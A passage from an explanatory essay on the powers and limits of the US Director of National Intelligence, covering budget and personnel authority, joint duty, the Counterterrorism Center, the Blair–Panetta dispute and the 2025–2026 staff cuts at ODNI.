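So a Director who wants ten NSA linguists at a counterterrorism centre today can no longer use that power to transfer them. The NSA can still lend them as detailees, employees who work temporarily for another agency and can be called back. This may be a smaller change than it seems, since former Directors had already complained that department heads could stall transfers. But relying on loans has worked poorly in the past. Before 2004, the staff that managed the intelligence community was supposed to consist largely of people on loan, but Wagner recalls that the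 agencies left many of the places empty. The staff was always short of people, especially people who knew the agencies' programmes.

The Director can also influence where people work by setting personnel policies for all the agencies. In 2023 Congress made these policies "binding". The Director previously had to "encourage" assignments between agencies and now must require them. The Director can also make service in more than one agency a condition of promotion. By law, agencies must promote civilians who serve with the Director at least as fast as those who stay at their home agency. Such policies cannot supply ten linguists within days, but over several years they can give ambitious linguists a reason to seek these assignments. However, the policies must be consistent with the armed forces' own personnel rules, and many intelligence staff are in uniform.

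The Director has full line authority only over ODNI, the Director's own staff, and can hire and dismiss people there with the same powers the CIA's director has at the CIA. For fiscal 2026, Congress authorised about $679 million for the account that supports the Director's management of the intelligence community, plus a classified amount.

### Choosing the agencies' chiefs

In section 106 of the *National Security Act of 1947*, as amended by the 2004 Act, Congress divided senior posts into three groups. The president fills the most important posts, usually with the Senate's consent, and the Director is involved before the president chooses.

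| The Director's part | Posts |
|---|---|
| Recommends a candidate to the president | Director of the CIA; the Director's own principal deputy |
| Must agree before a department head appoints or recommends anyone | Heads of the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency; intelligence chiefs at State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security; the FBI's senior intelligence official below its director |
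| Has a right to be consulted | Head of the Defense Intelligence Agency; head of Coast Guard intelligence; the assistant attorney general for national security |

The director of the FBI is not in any of these groups.

Since the reform, the secretary of defense can no longer recommend a new chief for the NSA, one of the agencies in the middle group, over the Director's objection. But the secretary and the Director can each make their case to the president, who can nominate anyone.

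The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed in May 2026 and sent to the full Senate, would have the Director appoint the heads of the national centres for counterterrorism and counterintelligence, whom the president now nominates. Both centres are already part of ODNI, so the Director would gain control within ODNI but not over the other agencies.

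### What Bush and Congress added in 2008 and 2010

The 2004 Act did not let the Director dismiss an agency's chief, and it left many of the Director's other powers vague. In 2007 McConnell, the second Director, acknowledged that the intelligence community's leaders had not fully defined those powers in guidance to the agencies. He pressed for a revision of Executive Order 12333, the 1981 presidential order that sets out what each intelligence agency does, and President Bush signed the revised version in July 2008. An executive order binds the executive branch but cannot override a statute, and a later president can change it.

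The revised order gave the Director a part in dismissing certain officials, but not the power to dismiss them. The Director and the secretary consult each other about removing chiefs whom the president appoints, such as the head of the NSA, and if they disagree, either may recommend removal to the president. The Director may ask a department head to remove an official whom the department head appointed. If the department head refuses, the dispute can go to the president. The Director may also recommend that the president dismiss the head of the CIA.

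Bush's order also added the under secretary of defense for intelligence and the most senior uniformed intelligence chiefs of the military services to the list of appointments on which the Director must be consulted. It gave departments a procedure for objecting under the non-abrogation clause, the compromise that protects department heads' legal responsibilities. Agencies were to carry out the Director's directives, and a department head who believed that one violated the clause was to raise it with the Director, the National Security Council or the president. This helped the Director by putting the burden on the department to complain. But it did not settle what the clause meant, and a secretary who had influence with the president had little to fear from the procedure.

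In October 2010, the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2010 gave the Director further powers, most notably the accountability review. If an agency fails badly, the Director can investigate it and recommend corrective action, including dismissing staff. The agency's head can refuse, but must then notify the congressional intelligence committees and give reasons. The Director still cannot order the agency to act, but its head may prefer following a recommendation to explaining a refusal to Congress.

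Other provisions gave the Director more control over expensive projects. The Director has to assess the vulnerabilities of each major new system, and reassess any system whose costs have grown critically. Such a project ends unless the Director explains to Congress why it is essential. The Director already had to approve each stage of major purchases in the national programme, but shares this power with the secretary of defense on Defense Department projects, which include the large satellites.

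The 2010 act also widened the uses of transferred money. Originally the Director could move it only from one part of the national programme to another. Since 2010 the Director has also been able to send it to other departments for shared intelligence systems, or outside the national programme to fill critical gaps in information sharing. The limits of $150 million and 5 percent did not change.

The CIA can buy things under looser rules than most agencies. The Director may now let another agency use some of those rules for a purchase if the national programme pays more than half the cost. The agency's head must first ask in writing and explain why the usual rules are not enough. A coordinator who cannot punish agencies may still get their cooperation by offering benefits like this one.

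### Each power and its limits

The table leaves out the president's general power to overrule the Director, which applies to every row.

| Power | Limit | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the national programme's budget request | Must follow the president's priorities | Congress, by appropriating different amounts |
| Direct OMB's release of appropriated money | Cannot cancel spending that Congress has required | A department's comptroller can delay it, but the Director must report this |
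| Approve or refuse agencies' own changes to national programme spending | National programme only | No one |
| Move money without a department's consent | Under $150 million and under 5 percent a year; higher priorities only | OMB; Congress |
| Move larger sums | Needs consent from the department head or deputy | The department; OMB; Congress |
| Influence the Military Intelligence Program | Guidance and participation only | Secretary of defense |
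| Approve major purchases | Joint decision for Defense projects | Secretary of defense |
| Transfer staff between agencies | Congress repealed the power in December 2025 | The lending agency can refuse a loan |
| Set personnel policies | Must consult departments and respect military personnel rules | No formal veto |
| Recommend a nominee to head the CIA | Advice only | The Senate can reject the nominee |
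| Refuse a department's choice for the NSA and similar posts | Binds the department head only | No one |
| Seek the dismissal of an agency's chief | Recommendation or request only | The department head, for officials he appoints |
| Review an agency's failures | Recommendations only | The agency's head, who must explain a refusal to Congress |

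## What did the office build in place of command?

The Director cannot order the NSA to help the FBI, but can give people at both agencies incentives to help. Successive Directors required staff to work outside their home agency before being promoted to senior rank, and offered analysts data and software that no single agency could provide. They seem to have had less success with officials assigned to lead the whole intelligence community's work on one country or problem, who had no money or promotions to offer.

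### Joint duty

Joint duty is a period of work outside one's home agency. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program* (2013), the governing directive, requires civilians to have joint duty credit or a waiver before they can reach senior rank, roughly the equivalent of a general or admiral. Congress had imposed a similar rule on military officers in 1986, and the 2004 Act required the Director to copy it as far as practicable.

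In February 2000, the Director of Central Intelligence had started a staff exchange programme without a promotion rule, and the programme failed. Ronald Sanders, the intelligence community's personnel chief from 2005 to 2010, and three other former officials recall in the CIA's Studies in Intelligence that many staff thought an exchange would hurt their careers, because the managers who could promote them were all at their home agencies.

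The new rule rests on the Director's power to set conditions for promotion. But department heads had always chosen their own senior staff, and their lawyers could cite the non-abrogation clause to defend that practice. They spent months disputing who could waive the rule. ODNI asked the White House to decide, but it sent the question back.

In 2007, after Robert Gates had replaced Rumsfeld as secretary of defense, Gates and McConnell agreed that Clapper, then Gates's under secretary for intelligence, could grant waivers for Defense employees after coordinating with the Director. Officials began calling the joint duty directive a "treaty". The name fits because the departments kept their legal powers and promised to use them in a particular way. The IBM Center for The Business of Government describes the agencies as voluntarily giving up some autonomy. Such a promise depends on the people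 who made it, although the rule may be firmer since Congress made the Director's personnel policies binding in 2023.

ODNI and the agencies also fought over what counted as joint duty. ODNI wanted to give credit only for real moves, while the agencies tried to get as many of their own posts as possible counted. One senior official said the meetings were among the "worst bureaucratic knife fights" he had seen in 30 years. The CIA won credit for all its chiefs of station, who run its offices abroad, and for every officer who briefed the president. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA who had pushed joint duty inside the agency, later called these cases "a bit of a stretch".

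ODNI's *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program Implementation Guidance* (2025) allows several ways to earn joint duty credit. The usual way is a posting of two to three years, though 12 months is enough. A degree from the National Intelligence University also counts, as do 179 days in a combat zone. ODNI can also approve posts inside an employee's home agency. The Director can exempt a senior job from the credit requirement if it needs very rare technical skills, or waive the requirement for one person if no qualified candidate has credit and the agency's work would suffer.

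The number of people who take part in the joint duty programme is hard to establish. According to an undated U.S. Army web page, *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program*, thousands took part over ten years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Intelligence Community Personnel* (2012) that every agency except the Coast Guard participated and that the agencies generally thought the programme useful. But ODNI had set no performance goals and had not used its data to measure progress, and five people had run its joint duty office in three years.

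ODNI's 2025 guidance sets numerical targets. Outgoing rotations must include at least 3 percent of each agency's eligible staff who still lack credit, so an agency with 1,000 such people needs 30 on rotation. However, ODNI counts everyone the agency nominates, whether or not another agency selects them, so an agency could meet its target without sending anyone.

The rule changed behaviour. Andrew Makridis, a former chief operating officer of the CIA, remembers many mid-level staff looking for joint posts and too few serious jobs for them. He thought joint duty had turned into box-checking. When Morell left in 2013, he did not believe joint duty had made much difference to the CIA's work. The 2025 guidance addresses part of Makridis's complaint. From January 2027, people seeking senior rank will generally need joint experience at grade 14 or above on the civil service's 15-grade scale, so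 a quick posting at grade 13 will usually no longer qualify.

The agencies once tried something closer to the military's system, in which the services manage officers' careers centrally. In late 2008 their senior administrators met at a CIA conference centre, shared their lists of likely future leaders, and traded people who needed experience elsewhere. Sanders and his co-authors wanted to make these exchanges routine, but there was never another one. The agencies went back to what one agency head had called "post and pray", advertising vacancies and waiting for volunteers.

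### An analyst goes to the Counterterrorism Center

In the 2004 Act, Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center and put it inside ODNI. The Director therefore has line authority over the Center, though many of its staff belong to other agencies. Michael Leiter, who ran it from 2007 to 2011, recalls having more than 300 analysts. Almost half of all his staff came from the CIA.

Tenet had already set up a similar centre at the CIA. Other agencies saw it as a CIA operation, and the CIA's own counterterrorism unit saw it as a rival. Moving the work to ODNI dealt with the first problem but not the second. Leiter describes a "running gun battle" with the CIA unit over matters such as who would write about the latest threat for the president. Morell says many CIA officers thought the Center duplicated work they already did well and took resources away from it.

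Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) who studies militant groups in Yemen applies for a two-year post at the Center. She needs the DIA to nominate her, the Center chooses among the candidates, and both agencies and the analyst sign an agreement. The Center normally covers her salary, but the DIA still runs her payroll.

She can now see far more than she could at the DIA. By 2010 the Center had brought together more than 30 intelligence, military, law enforcement and homeland security networks, according to Benjamin Powell, a former general counsel of ODNI. She might find a suspect's name in a military report and then look for him in travel records.

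Her access has limits. Leiter found that CIA operational reports and FBI case files could be hard to get, sometimes for good security reasons and sometimes not. She may also be unable to search all 30 networks in the building at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform After Five Years* (2010) recounts that, after the Center missed signs of a plot against an airliner in December 2009, two senators complained that its technology made it hard to search several databases at once. She also cannot always pass on what she finds, because an agency may share information with a second agency without allowing it to go to a third, as a March 2009 essay in The American Interest explained.

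She can write assessments, including some for the president's daily briefing, and join the video conferences the Center runs three times a day for the counterterrorism agencies. Leiter's Friday threat briefing grew to about 80 people, because almost every week somebody from another agency knew something useful. An FBI analyst might mention that the Bureau had information on a suspect, or an imagery analyst might know of a special way to collect more. This is close to the joint action the 9/11 Commission wanted.

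The Center also keeps the government's classified database of known and suspected terrorists, a service that even agencies that resented the Center needed. The database feeds an unclassified FBI list that visa officers, border staff and local police can check. Before 2001, part of the watchlist was kept on index cards.

But neither the analyst nor the Center's director can order a CIA station to recruit a source or an FBI office to follow someone.

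Her supervisor at the Center sets her objectives and writes her performance review, in the DIA's format and by the DIA's deadline. The Center can also give her a bonus. The DIA controls almost everything else. It keeps her personnel file, runs the promotion process and decides whether her time away earns joint duty credit. If the DIA denies the credit, her appeal reaches ODNI only if the DIA's own personnel chief approves in writing.

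The DIA must also find her a job to come back to, at the same grade or higher. If it has not done so 90 days before her posting ends, she can ask ODNI for help.

ODNI's 2013 directive extends the law's safeguard against slower promotion to everyone with joint duty credit. But a rule about promotion rates does not protect any individual. If the analyst spends two years writing papers that contradict the DIA's, the people she contradicted may have a say in her next promotion.

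Melissa Hathaway, who led an interagency cyber task force under McConnell, faced the same problem when managing borrowed staff. She writes that the leader of a joint team rarely knows every agency's personnel system well enough to write reviews, recommend raises and nominate people for awards. She adds that most agencies do not send their best leaders because they do not want to lose them.

### Planning without command

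Congress gave the Center a second job beyond intelligence, planning the whole government's work against terrorism and assigning responsibilities to departments. The Center's director answers to the president for this planning and to the Director of National Intelligence for everything else, and may not direct operations. *Leadership Reflections on the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (Hayden, McConnell and colleagues, 2024) calls the planning role "ill-defined".

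The first plan was a long summary of all the ways the government would fight terrorism. Leiter admits that many people could not tell whether it changed anything or just recorded what departments were already doing. Later the planners worked on narrower subjects, such as a single threat or region, and drew up options for senior officials to choose from.

This gave the planners some leverage, because they could compare what a department said with what it spent. Some departments had promised far more than their budgets could support, and the comparison embarrassed them. But the planners needed the National Security Council's backing to look this closely. Leiter thinks the work was valuable but concedes that he is biased and that its effect is hard to measure.

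### Common standards and shared computing

After intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs, Congress also wrote standards for analysis into the 2004 Act. Analysts must say how reliable their sources are and how confident they are in their conclusions, separate evidence from assumptions and, where appropriate, consider alternative explanations. ODNI checks a sample of each agency's work against the standards and reports to Congress.

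Thomas Fingar, ODNI's first head of analysis, tried to keep these checks from becoming a contest among agencies. He gave Congress a single report on the whole intelligence community and sent each agency its own results privately, with an offer of help. The DIA and the FBI were especially eager to accept.

He had more trouble with a compulsory joint course for new analysts. Smaller agencies generally liked it, but one of the largest resisted fiercely. According to Patrick Neary, an ODNI official and severe critic of the reform quoted by the Congressional Research Service, a compromise cut the course from a month to two weeks and made it optional, and the CIA stopped taking part.

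Fingar believes the quality of analysis improved, and recalls President Bush crediting him with restoring the president's confidence in it. This is weak evidence, since Fingar ran the programme and Bush had appointed the people in charge of it.

An analyst cannot ask for a report she does not know exists, so ODNI's rules on sharing, issued in January 2009 as Directive 501, separate finding a report from reading it. Agencies must label their intelligence so that people elsewhere can discover it. An official at the agency that produced a report handles requests to read it, and an agency needs the Director's approval to hide a report altogether. These rules would have helped the CIA trace Nawaf al Hazmi in January 2000, but somebody would still have had to search, and the NSA might have refused to let them read what they found.

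Fingar's staff also built A-Space, an online workspace where analysts from different agencies could share reports and drafts. More than 100 analysts helped design it. Nobody had to use it, but Fingar reports a usage rate above 90 percent within weeks. Analysts had to be listed in a directory of expertise to get in, which gave them a reason to sign up for the directory. Earlier attempts at such a directory had struggled, partly because analysts feared that it would help other offices poach or reassign them.

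The Director has stronger legal powers over shared computing. The 2004 Act lets him set technical standards for the whole community and direct purchases for its common systems. In 2008 ODNI began planning a common data centre, which grew into a programme for shared cloud computing and applications and a single desktop. Patrick Gorman, a former acting chief information officer at ODNI, dates the resulting contract with Amazon Web Services to 2014. The agencies got commercial technology without each having to build its own version. Gorman says they adopted new technology much faster as a result, but he gives no figures for savings or for how much work each agency moved to the shared systems.

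### Why the mission managers struggled

The tools that caught on gave people something they wanted, such as a promotion, better data or a reliable list of suspects. The Center also benefited from having one clear subject. But the early mission managers found that a narrow mission is not enough by itself.

The commission that Bush appointed to study the Iraq failure proposed mission managers in 2005. Each would lead the intelligence community's work on one problem while the existing agencies did the analysis. ODNI appointed managers for Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, counterproliferation, and counterintelligence. In December 2006 John Negroponte, the first Director, issued a directive that let them set priorities, assign tasks to collectors and analysts, and recommend where money should go.

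That is close to command on paper, but the 2009 essay in The American Interest still listed clear authority for the mission managers as a goal for the next administration. It urged the Director to choose people of greater stature, back them against reluctant agencies and take them along to brief the president. This advice would have been unnecessary if the 2006 directive had worked as written.

If the manager for Iran asks the NSA to intercept more Iranian communications, the NSA's chief can reply that his equipment is busy supporting troops in Iraq. The manager can recommend more money for the NSA but cannot provide it, and does not decide promotions there. Only the Director or the president can put real pressure on the agency, and they have time for only a few such disputes.

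ODNI's National Intelligence Coordination Center, which opened in 2007 to help steer collection across the agencies, had a similar weakness. Neary wrote that the center received no live information from the big collection agencies. Its staff had to request data by hand and hope for an answer, and they had no quick way to order a change. The Congressional Research Service noted that some people attributed his views to frustration, but it did not consider any of his criticisms baseless.

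Clapper later moved to a system of national intelligence managers, each responsible for one region or problem across all the agencies. They work out what policymakers need to know about their subject, what is missing and which agencies could supply it. Fingar regretted that they took over tasks from the national intelligence officers, the community's senior analysts on each subject. There is little public evidence on whether the new managers changed what agencies collect. Morell thinks one of the most useful things a Director can do is get all the collectors into a room, ask each how it could close a particular gap, and hold them to the plan.

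Hathaway's cyber task force had a mission manager's job but much more to work with. In September 2007 President Bush approved her group's plan and ordered the White House budget office to find new money for it, so agencies did not have to cut other programmes to pay for it. The task force combined the agencies' requests into one budget, and Congress granted nearly all of it. Every quarter the task force reported to the president on the plan's progress and on which agencies were not spending their money as planned.

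Even then, agencies were reluctant to tell the wider group about their most sensitive capabilities. In 2015 Clapper replaced the task force with a centre that coordinated analysis but did not manage the agencies' cyber programmes. According to Hathaway, the agencies then went back to working separately.

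## What happens when an agency resists or the president withdraws support?

In May 2009, the head of the CIA told his staff to ignore a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House later took the CIA's side. In 2010, the Director and the secretary of defense agreed to separate the intelligence budget from the Pentagon's budget, but Congress barred them from even planning the change. Beginning in 2025, the president wanted the Director's office to be smaller, and within eighteen months it lost more than 40 percent of its staff.

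### Blair and the station chiefs

CIA station chiefs usually work in American embassies. According to CBS News' *CIA Ahead in Intelligence Turf War*, for about fifty years they had managed relations with foreign intelligence services and coordinated, and sometimes restrained, the work of other American agencies there. Since 2005 they had also been the Director's representatives abroad.

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who became the third Director in January 2009, wanted to make exceptions. A former senior official told CBS News that Blair might want the senior NSA officer to represent him in countries where the United States has few spies and relies mostly on intercepted communications. His predecessor, McConnell, had tried something similar in 2008, but the CIA stopped it.

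Blair issued a classified directive on 19 May claiming the right to choose. The next day Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told agency employees to ignore it, according to the New York Times report *Turf Battles on Intelligence Pose Test for Spy Chiefs* (Mazzetti, 2009). A HeraldNet column, *Dueling spy chiefs* (2009), gives a more favorable account of Panetta's reasons. It says he thought the White House was still reviewing the question and wanted station chiefs to disregard the directive until the National Security Council had settled it.

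The Times described the directive as a claim of authority to pick the top American spy in every country. But Blair told a Senate committee that station chiefs would have kept that role in the great majority of cases (*Prepared Statement of Dennis C. Blair*, 2011).

Panetta's legal position looked weak. According to Government Executive's *Paper Chief?* (2009), Blair's office had statutory authority to choose the representatives. By law, the CIA's director reports to the Director. The non-abrogation clause was little help to Panetta because it protects the heads of departments, and the CIA is not part of one. Blair probably had enough authority in this dispute and still lost, although critics often complain, as *Statutory Struggles of Administrative Agencies* (2014) notes, that Congress gave the Director too little.

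The CIA did have practical objections. With two senior intelligence officers in one embassy, ambassadors and foreign intelligence services might not know which one had authority, and urgent operations could slow down. The Pentagon had made a similar argument in 2004 against giving the NSA's head two superiors. The argument is less persuasive here because the station chief would still have run the CIA's own spying, but the concern about confusing foreign services was reasonable.

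The dispute went to James Jones, President Obama's national security adviser. Vice President Joe Biden also intervened, and in November the White House decided that CIA officers would keep all the posts, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA spy missions will be reviewed* reported. Panetta signed the agreement almost immediately. Blair refused, so Jones imposed the decision in a classified memo the next month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House brokers intelligence dispute* (2009).

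Blair had also asked for a place in the chain of command for covert action, the secret operations that the president orders and the CIA carries out, such as drone strikes in Pakistan. The White House refused this too, but required the CIA to work closely with him on sensitive operations. Blair told his staff that he was now responsible for assessing how well such operations worked. Other officials said nothing had changed.

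On 23 December he signed a revised directive, ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Representatives*. Under it, the CIA station chief represents the Director "in all cases". If a station chief does the job badly, the Director can complain to the head of the CIA, and can recommend removal if there is no improvement after six months. The Director still chooses the representatives at major military organisations.

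Panetta told his staff to disregard an order from Blair, his nominal superior, and kept his job, which suggests that Blair's office was weak. Blair's loss in the dispute does not prove this by itself, because the White House may simply have thought the CIA was right. Blair also had critics elsewhere, including a congressional official who told the Los Angeles Times that Blair wanted to brief the president, attend every meeting, run the station chiefs and manage covert action.

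Blair left in 2010, after about a year and a half. The quarrel with Panetta was probably not the only reason, because the intelligence community had also missed the plot against an airliner in December 2009. He told the senators that he could have led further reform "had I enjoyed the support of the President and his staff".

He is not a neutral witness, but he says specifically that the White House left him out of the final meetings on Afghanistan and Pakistan policy in autumn 2009. He also says he got on very well with the heads of the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, which Congress had fought over in 2004, and that his trouble came from the CIA, which could take its case directly to the White House.

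### The budget plan that Congress blocked

James Clapper, Blair's successor, had argued as an under secretary of defense that the Pentagon should keep its authority over the national intelligence budget. By his confirmation hearing in July 2010, he had changed his mind. He told senators that once the government published the total, it would no longer need to hide the money in the Defense budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that tracked government secrecy.

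In November Clapper announced a "conceptual agreement" with Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, to move the national intelligence budget out of the Pentagon's control. Nakashima's Washington Post report, *National intelligence director says budget will be moved from Pentagon control*, put the sum at $53 billion and the target date at 2013. The separate military intelligence budget of $27 billion would have stayed in the Pentagon. Clapper called the plan a "win-win" because it would take $50 billion off the Pentagon's headline budget and give his office more authority over how agencies spent the money. The plan was close to the separate appropriation that the 9/11 Commission had wanted in 2004, and this time the secretary of defense supported it.

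A congressional aide and a former intelligence official urged caution at the time, according to *Intel Critic Hired To Shake Things Up* (2010). The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending and Appropriations* also points out that some collection systems can serve both national and tactical purposes, which makes it harder to separate the budgets. As of February 2011, the Pentagon said it had made no final decision.

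The House Appropriations Committee ended the discussion of a separate intelligence budget. Its defense bill for fiscal 2012 barred the use of any funds to "plan, prepare for, or otherwise take any action" to separate that budget from the defense budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bill Would Keep Intelligence Spending in Defense Budget* (2011). The House passed the bill. The Federation's *Prospects Fade for a Separate Intelligence Budget* reports that Clapper told an audience the move "ain't gonna happen" before the Senate had agreed to the ban. The final spending bill for 2013 included the same ban.

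Clapper and Gates had settled the dispute that nearly stopped the 2004 Act from passing, but their agreement did not bind Congress. The defense appropriations subcommittees would probably have lost control of about $50 billion, and they also objected to much smaller transfers under Clapper.

### How the president shrank the office

President Trump distrusted the intelligence agencies, which he believed had undermined him in his first term. When he returned to office in January 2025, ODNI had about 2,000 staff. He and Tulsi Gabbard, his first Director of the new term, discussed closing it. Gabbard told him she was fine with being the last Director, but her review had found the office still useful, according to an Axios report cited in The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025).

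In August 2025 Gabbard announced "ODNI 2.0", a reorganisation that she said would cut the office by more than 40 percent and save over $700 million a year. A senior ODNI official told CBS News that staff would fall from about 2,000 in February to a target of 1,300. That is a 35 percent cut, the figure Defense One (2025) also reached. ABC News' *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* gives a lower starting point of 1,850, which would make the cut about 30 percent. Cutting 700 jobs would save $700 million a year only if each job cost $1 million, so most of the savings must come from something other than salaries.

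Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted to go further, and in June 2025 he had introduced the *Intelligence Community Efficiency and Effectiveness Act of 2025*, which would cap ODNI's full-time staff at 650. His office said the bill would also abolish the national intelligence managers and the Director's power to transfer staff. The bill was still in committee in May 2026, according to the bill tracker ModernAction, but Congress had already repealed the transfer power in the defense act of December 2025.

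Gabbard left in June 2026 after her husband became ill. Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing regulator with no national security experience, as acting Director. *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* (Banco 2026, Reuters) quotes Trump as saying of the office, "I'd like to see it smaller." He told the Wall Street Journal that an acting Director was "less shackled", according to ABC News' *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say*.

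Pulte took over on 19 June and made his first cuts within days. He announced a third round on 10 July and a fifth, "near final" round on 28 July, a few hours before the Senate voted on his successor.

The size of these cuts is disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026), a Washington Post report, bases its figure of about 200 on data the administration had given Congress by 23 July. That figure includes some people who left in Gabbard's last weeks. Pulte said on 28 July that he had cut about 30 percent of the staff within weeks. From a staff of 1,300, that would be 390 people, nearly twice the Post's figure. Both figures could be right only if Pulte removed almost as many people in the last few days as the office had lost in the previous seven weeks, or if he started from a different total. The size of the workforce is classified,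 and a spokeswoman for Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, said Pulte had not given the committee the information needed to check his claim.

| Date | Approximate staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2,000 (or 1,850) | ODNI official (ABC News) |
| Mid-August 2025 | 1,500 | ODNI official |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1,300 | Congressional aides |
| 23 July 2026 | 1,100 | 1,300 less the 200 reported to Congress |
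| 28 July 2026 | 900 | 1,300 less the 30 percent Pulte claimed |

Democrats also protested Pulte's appointment by refusing to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. It lapsed for the first time in June. Collection continued because companies kept complying, but Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that any company could challenge a request (Defense One's *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* (2026)).

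### Why borrowed staff can leave so fast

In his first round of staff cuts, Pulte fired six people and sent 45 detailees back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*.

Sending a detailee home is much easier than abolishing a job. If ODNI ends the loan of a DIA analyst early, it loses an analyst, just as it would by firing her. But she keeps her federal job, so she has less reason to fight the decision, and Congress does not have to vote on it.

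This helps explain why people described the same cuts so differently. Pulte announced "terminations", but officials told CNN that many of the people involved were still working for the government (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*). Cutting ODNI's headcount also saves the government less than it appears to, because another agency keeps paying these employees' salaries.

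Detailees, who are on loan from other agencies, are supposed to bring knowledge of their home agencies and take back some understanding of the others. An office that relies on them has few permanent staff. Before 2004, the lending agencies could weaken the intelligence community's management staff by leaving borrowed posts empty. In 2026, the office's acting head sent the detailees back to their agencies, which regained experienced people.

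These cuts are also easy to reverse in principle, since most of the people still have security clearances and know the work, but someone has to persuade them to return. A US official told CNN that ODNI had gone from a desirable posting to one that people avoided. The joint duty rule gives ambitious officers a reason to work outside their home agencies, but they can earn the credit in a safer posting than ODNI.

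### How large should the office be?

Many people who criticised Pulte's cuts also thought the office was too big. Warner and Himes wrote that there was room for "responsible reductions". John Sipher, a former CIA station chief, has argued for dismantling ODNI, but he told the Washington Post that Pulte's cuts were the wrong way to shrink it (report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged*, 2026).

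Senator Tom Cotton argues that coordination at ODNI creates work of its own. He complained in 2025 that "coordinators coordinate with other coordinators" there. An agency loses time when it must clear a paper with several offices above it, and an ODNI unit that studies the same subject as a CIA unit may add little. CIA officers had made similar complaints about the National Counterterrorism Center. At Clayton's confirmation hearing in July 2026, Cotton said ODNI's staff should number in the dozens, or a couple of hundred at most. In remarks published by his office, he added that many of its functions were necessary but could move to other agencies.

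The claim that ODNI grew far beyond what Congress intended is harder to judge. The 9/11 Commission had imagined a staff of several hundred. The Washington Times (2020) reported that ODNI had 1,700 to 2,000 staff, a level the office said had been steady since 2005. Daniel Hoffman, a former CIA station chief, told the paper that the office "ballooned at inception", a complaint about rapid early growth rather than steady growth. The Counterterrorism Center had roughly doubled in ten years, to about 1,000 people, so the rest of the office must have shrunk if the total stayed level.

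The total includes the Center, so comparing it with the Commission's figure is a little unfair. Cotton's cap of 650 would be smaller than the Center alone was in 2020. Meeting the cap would mean moving the Center elsewhere or cutting it drastically, and moving it would not shrink the intelligence community.

Who left matters more than how many left. Pulte put Will Ruger on leave. As deputy director for mission integration, Ruger oversaw the president's daily briefing and the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments. About 20 people left the council or lost their posts there, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Each agency can write about China without the council, but then someone else has to find out where the agencies disagree and tell the president. The Daily Wire reported that some conservatives also worried Pulte would leave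 the office too weak.

Gabbard's reorganisation had already broken up or scaled back several specialist centres, including the cyber centre that Clapper set up in 2015 and the one that tracked biological and nuclear weapons. At Clayton's hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked him to restore them, but he would not commit to doing so (MeriTalk).

The cuts may have been more careful than this suggests. One source told CBS News that they were thoughtful and methodical, and that some of Pulte's deputies had wanted to go further. The Counterterrorism Center, which also relies heavily on borrowed staff, was largely spared. That means officials were choosing between functions rather than just sending home whoever was easiest to remove, which also makes the losses at the council look deliberate.

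Politics probably influenced that choice. In 2025 Gabbard had dismissed the council's chair and vice chair after it found that Venezuela's government was most likely not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. Trump had said the opposite to justify deporting alleged members. An office that depends on the president's goodwill may struggle to tell him what he does not want to hear.

Mike Casey, who used to run ODNI's counterintelligence centre, agreed that parts of the office had grown too big. But he told CNN that Trump's appointees had "just fired people" without rethinking what the office did. Some of its work is dull but necessary, such as setting security standards for classified rooms so that people from different agencies can work in the same building. A smaller office could still do this if someone decided which jobs to keep before choosing whom to remove.

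### What the law secures, and what the president adds

A president who dislikes the Director cannot abolish the post by himself, because Congress created it. The Director also kept his legal powers over the budget request and appointments when the staff shrank.

But using these powers takes staff. When Blair arrived in 2009, he found no system for analysing the costs and risks of major budget decisions, although the Director had held the power to make them for four years. Congress was holding back hundreds of millions of dollars for one type of collection system until his office produced a realistic plan. Blair created a unit to do the analysis, and he says that Congress then got its plan and the programme went ahead. Cotton may be right that a few hundred people would be enough for this work, but they would have to include budget analysts who understood satellites.

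Every Director formally has other powers that depend on the president in practice. According to Blair, the only Director who had recommended a head for the CIA by 2011 was Negroponte, who put forward Michael Hayden. Blair was consulted before Obama chose Panetta, but thought the campaign staff had more influence.

The Director's access also depends on the president's support. The Director is supposed to be the president's main intelligence adviser, yet the White House kept Blair out of the last Afghanistan meetings, and press reports said Gabbard was left out of major decisions on Iran (Just Security). CIA Director John Ratcliffe had in effect become Trump's main intelligence adviser. In July 2026, Pulte and Ratcliffe argued loudly over how much to black out in documents about the 2020 election. Pulte backed down, even though he was Trump's ally and formally Ratcliffe's superior.

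A president can also support the Director without supporting the office. Trump was pleased with Pulte because Pulte was cutting ODNI, which left him with fewer resources for coordinating the agencies.

### Clayton begins to rebuild

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, by 51 votes to 47 on 28 July. Cotton had said he understood that Clayton would finish Gabbard's work of shrinking the office. In his opening remarks, Clayton promised better coordination but did not say how many people it would take (*Statement of Jay Clayton*, 2026).

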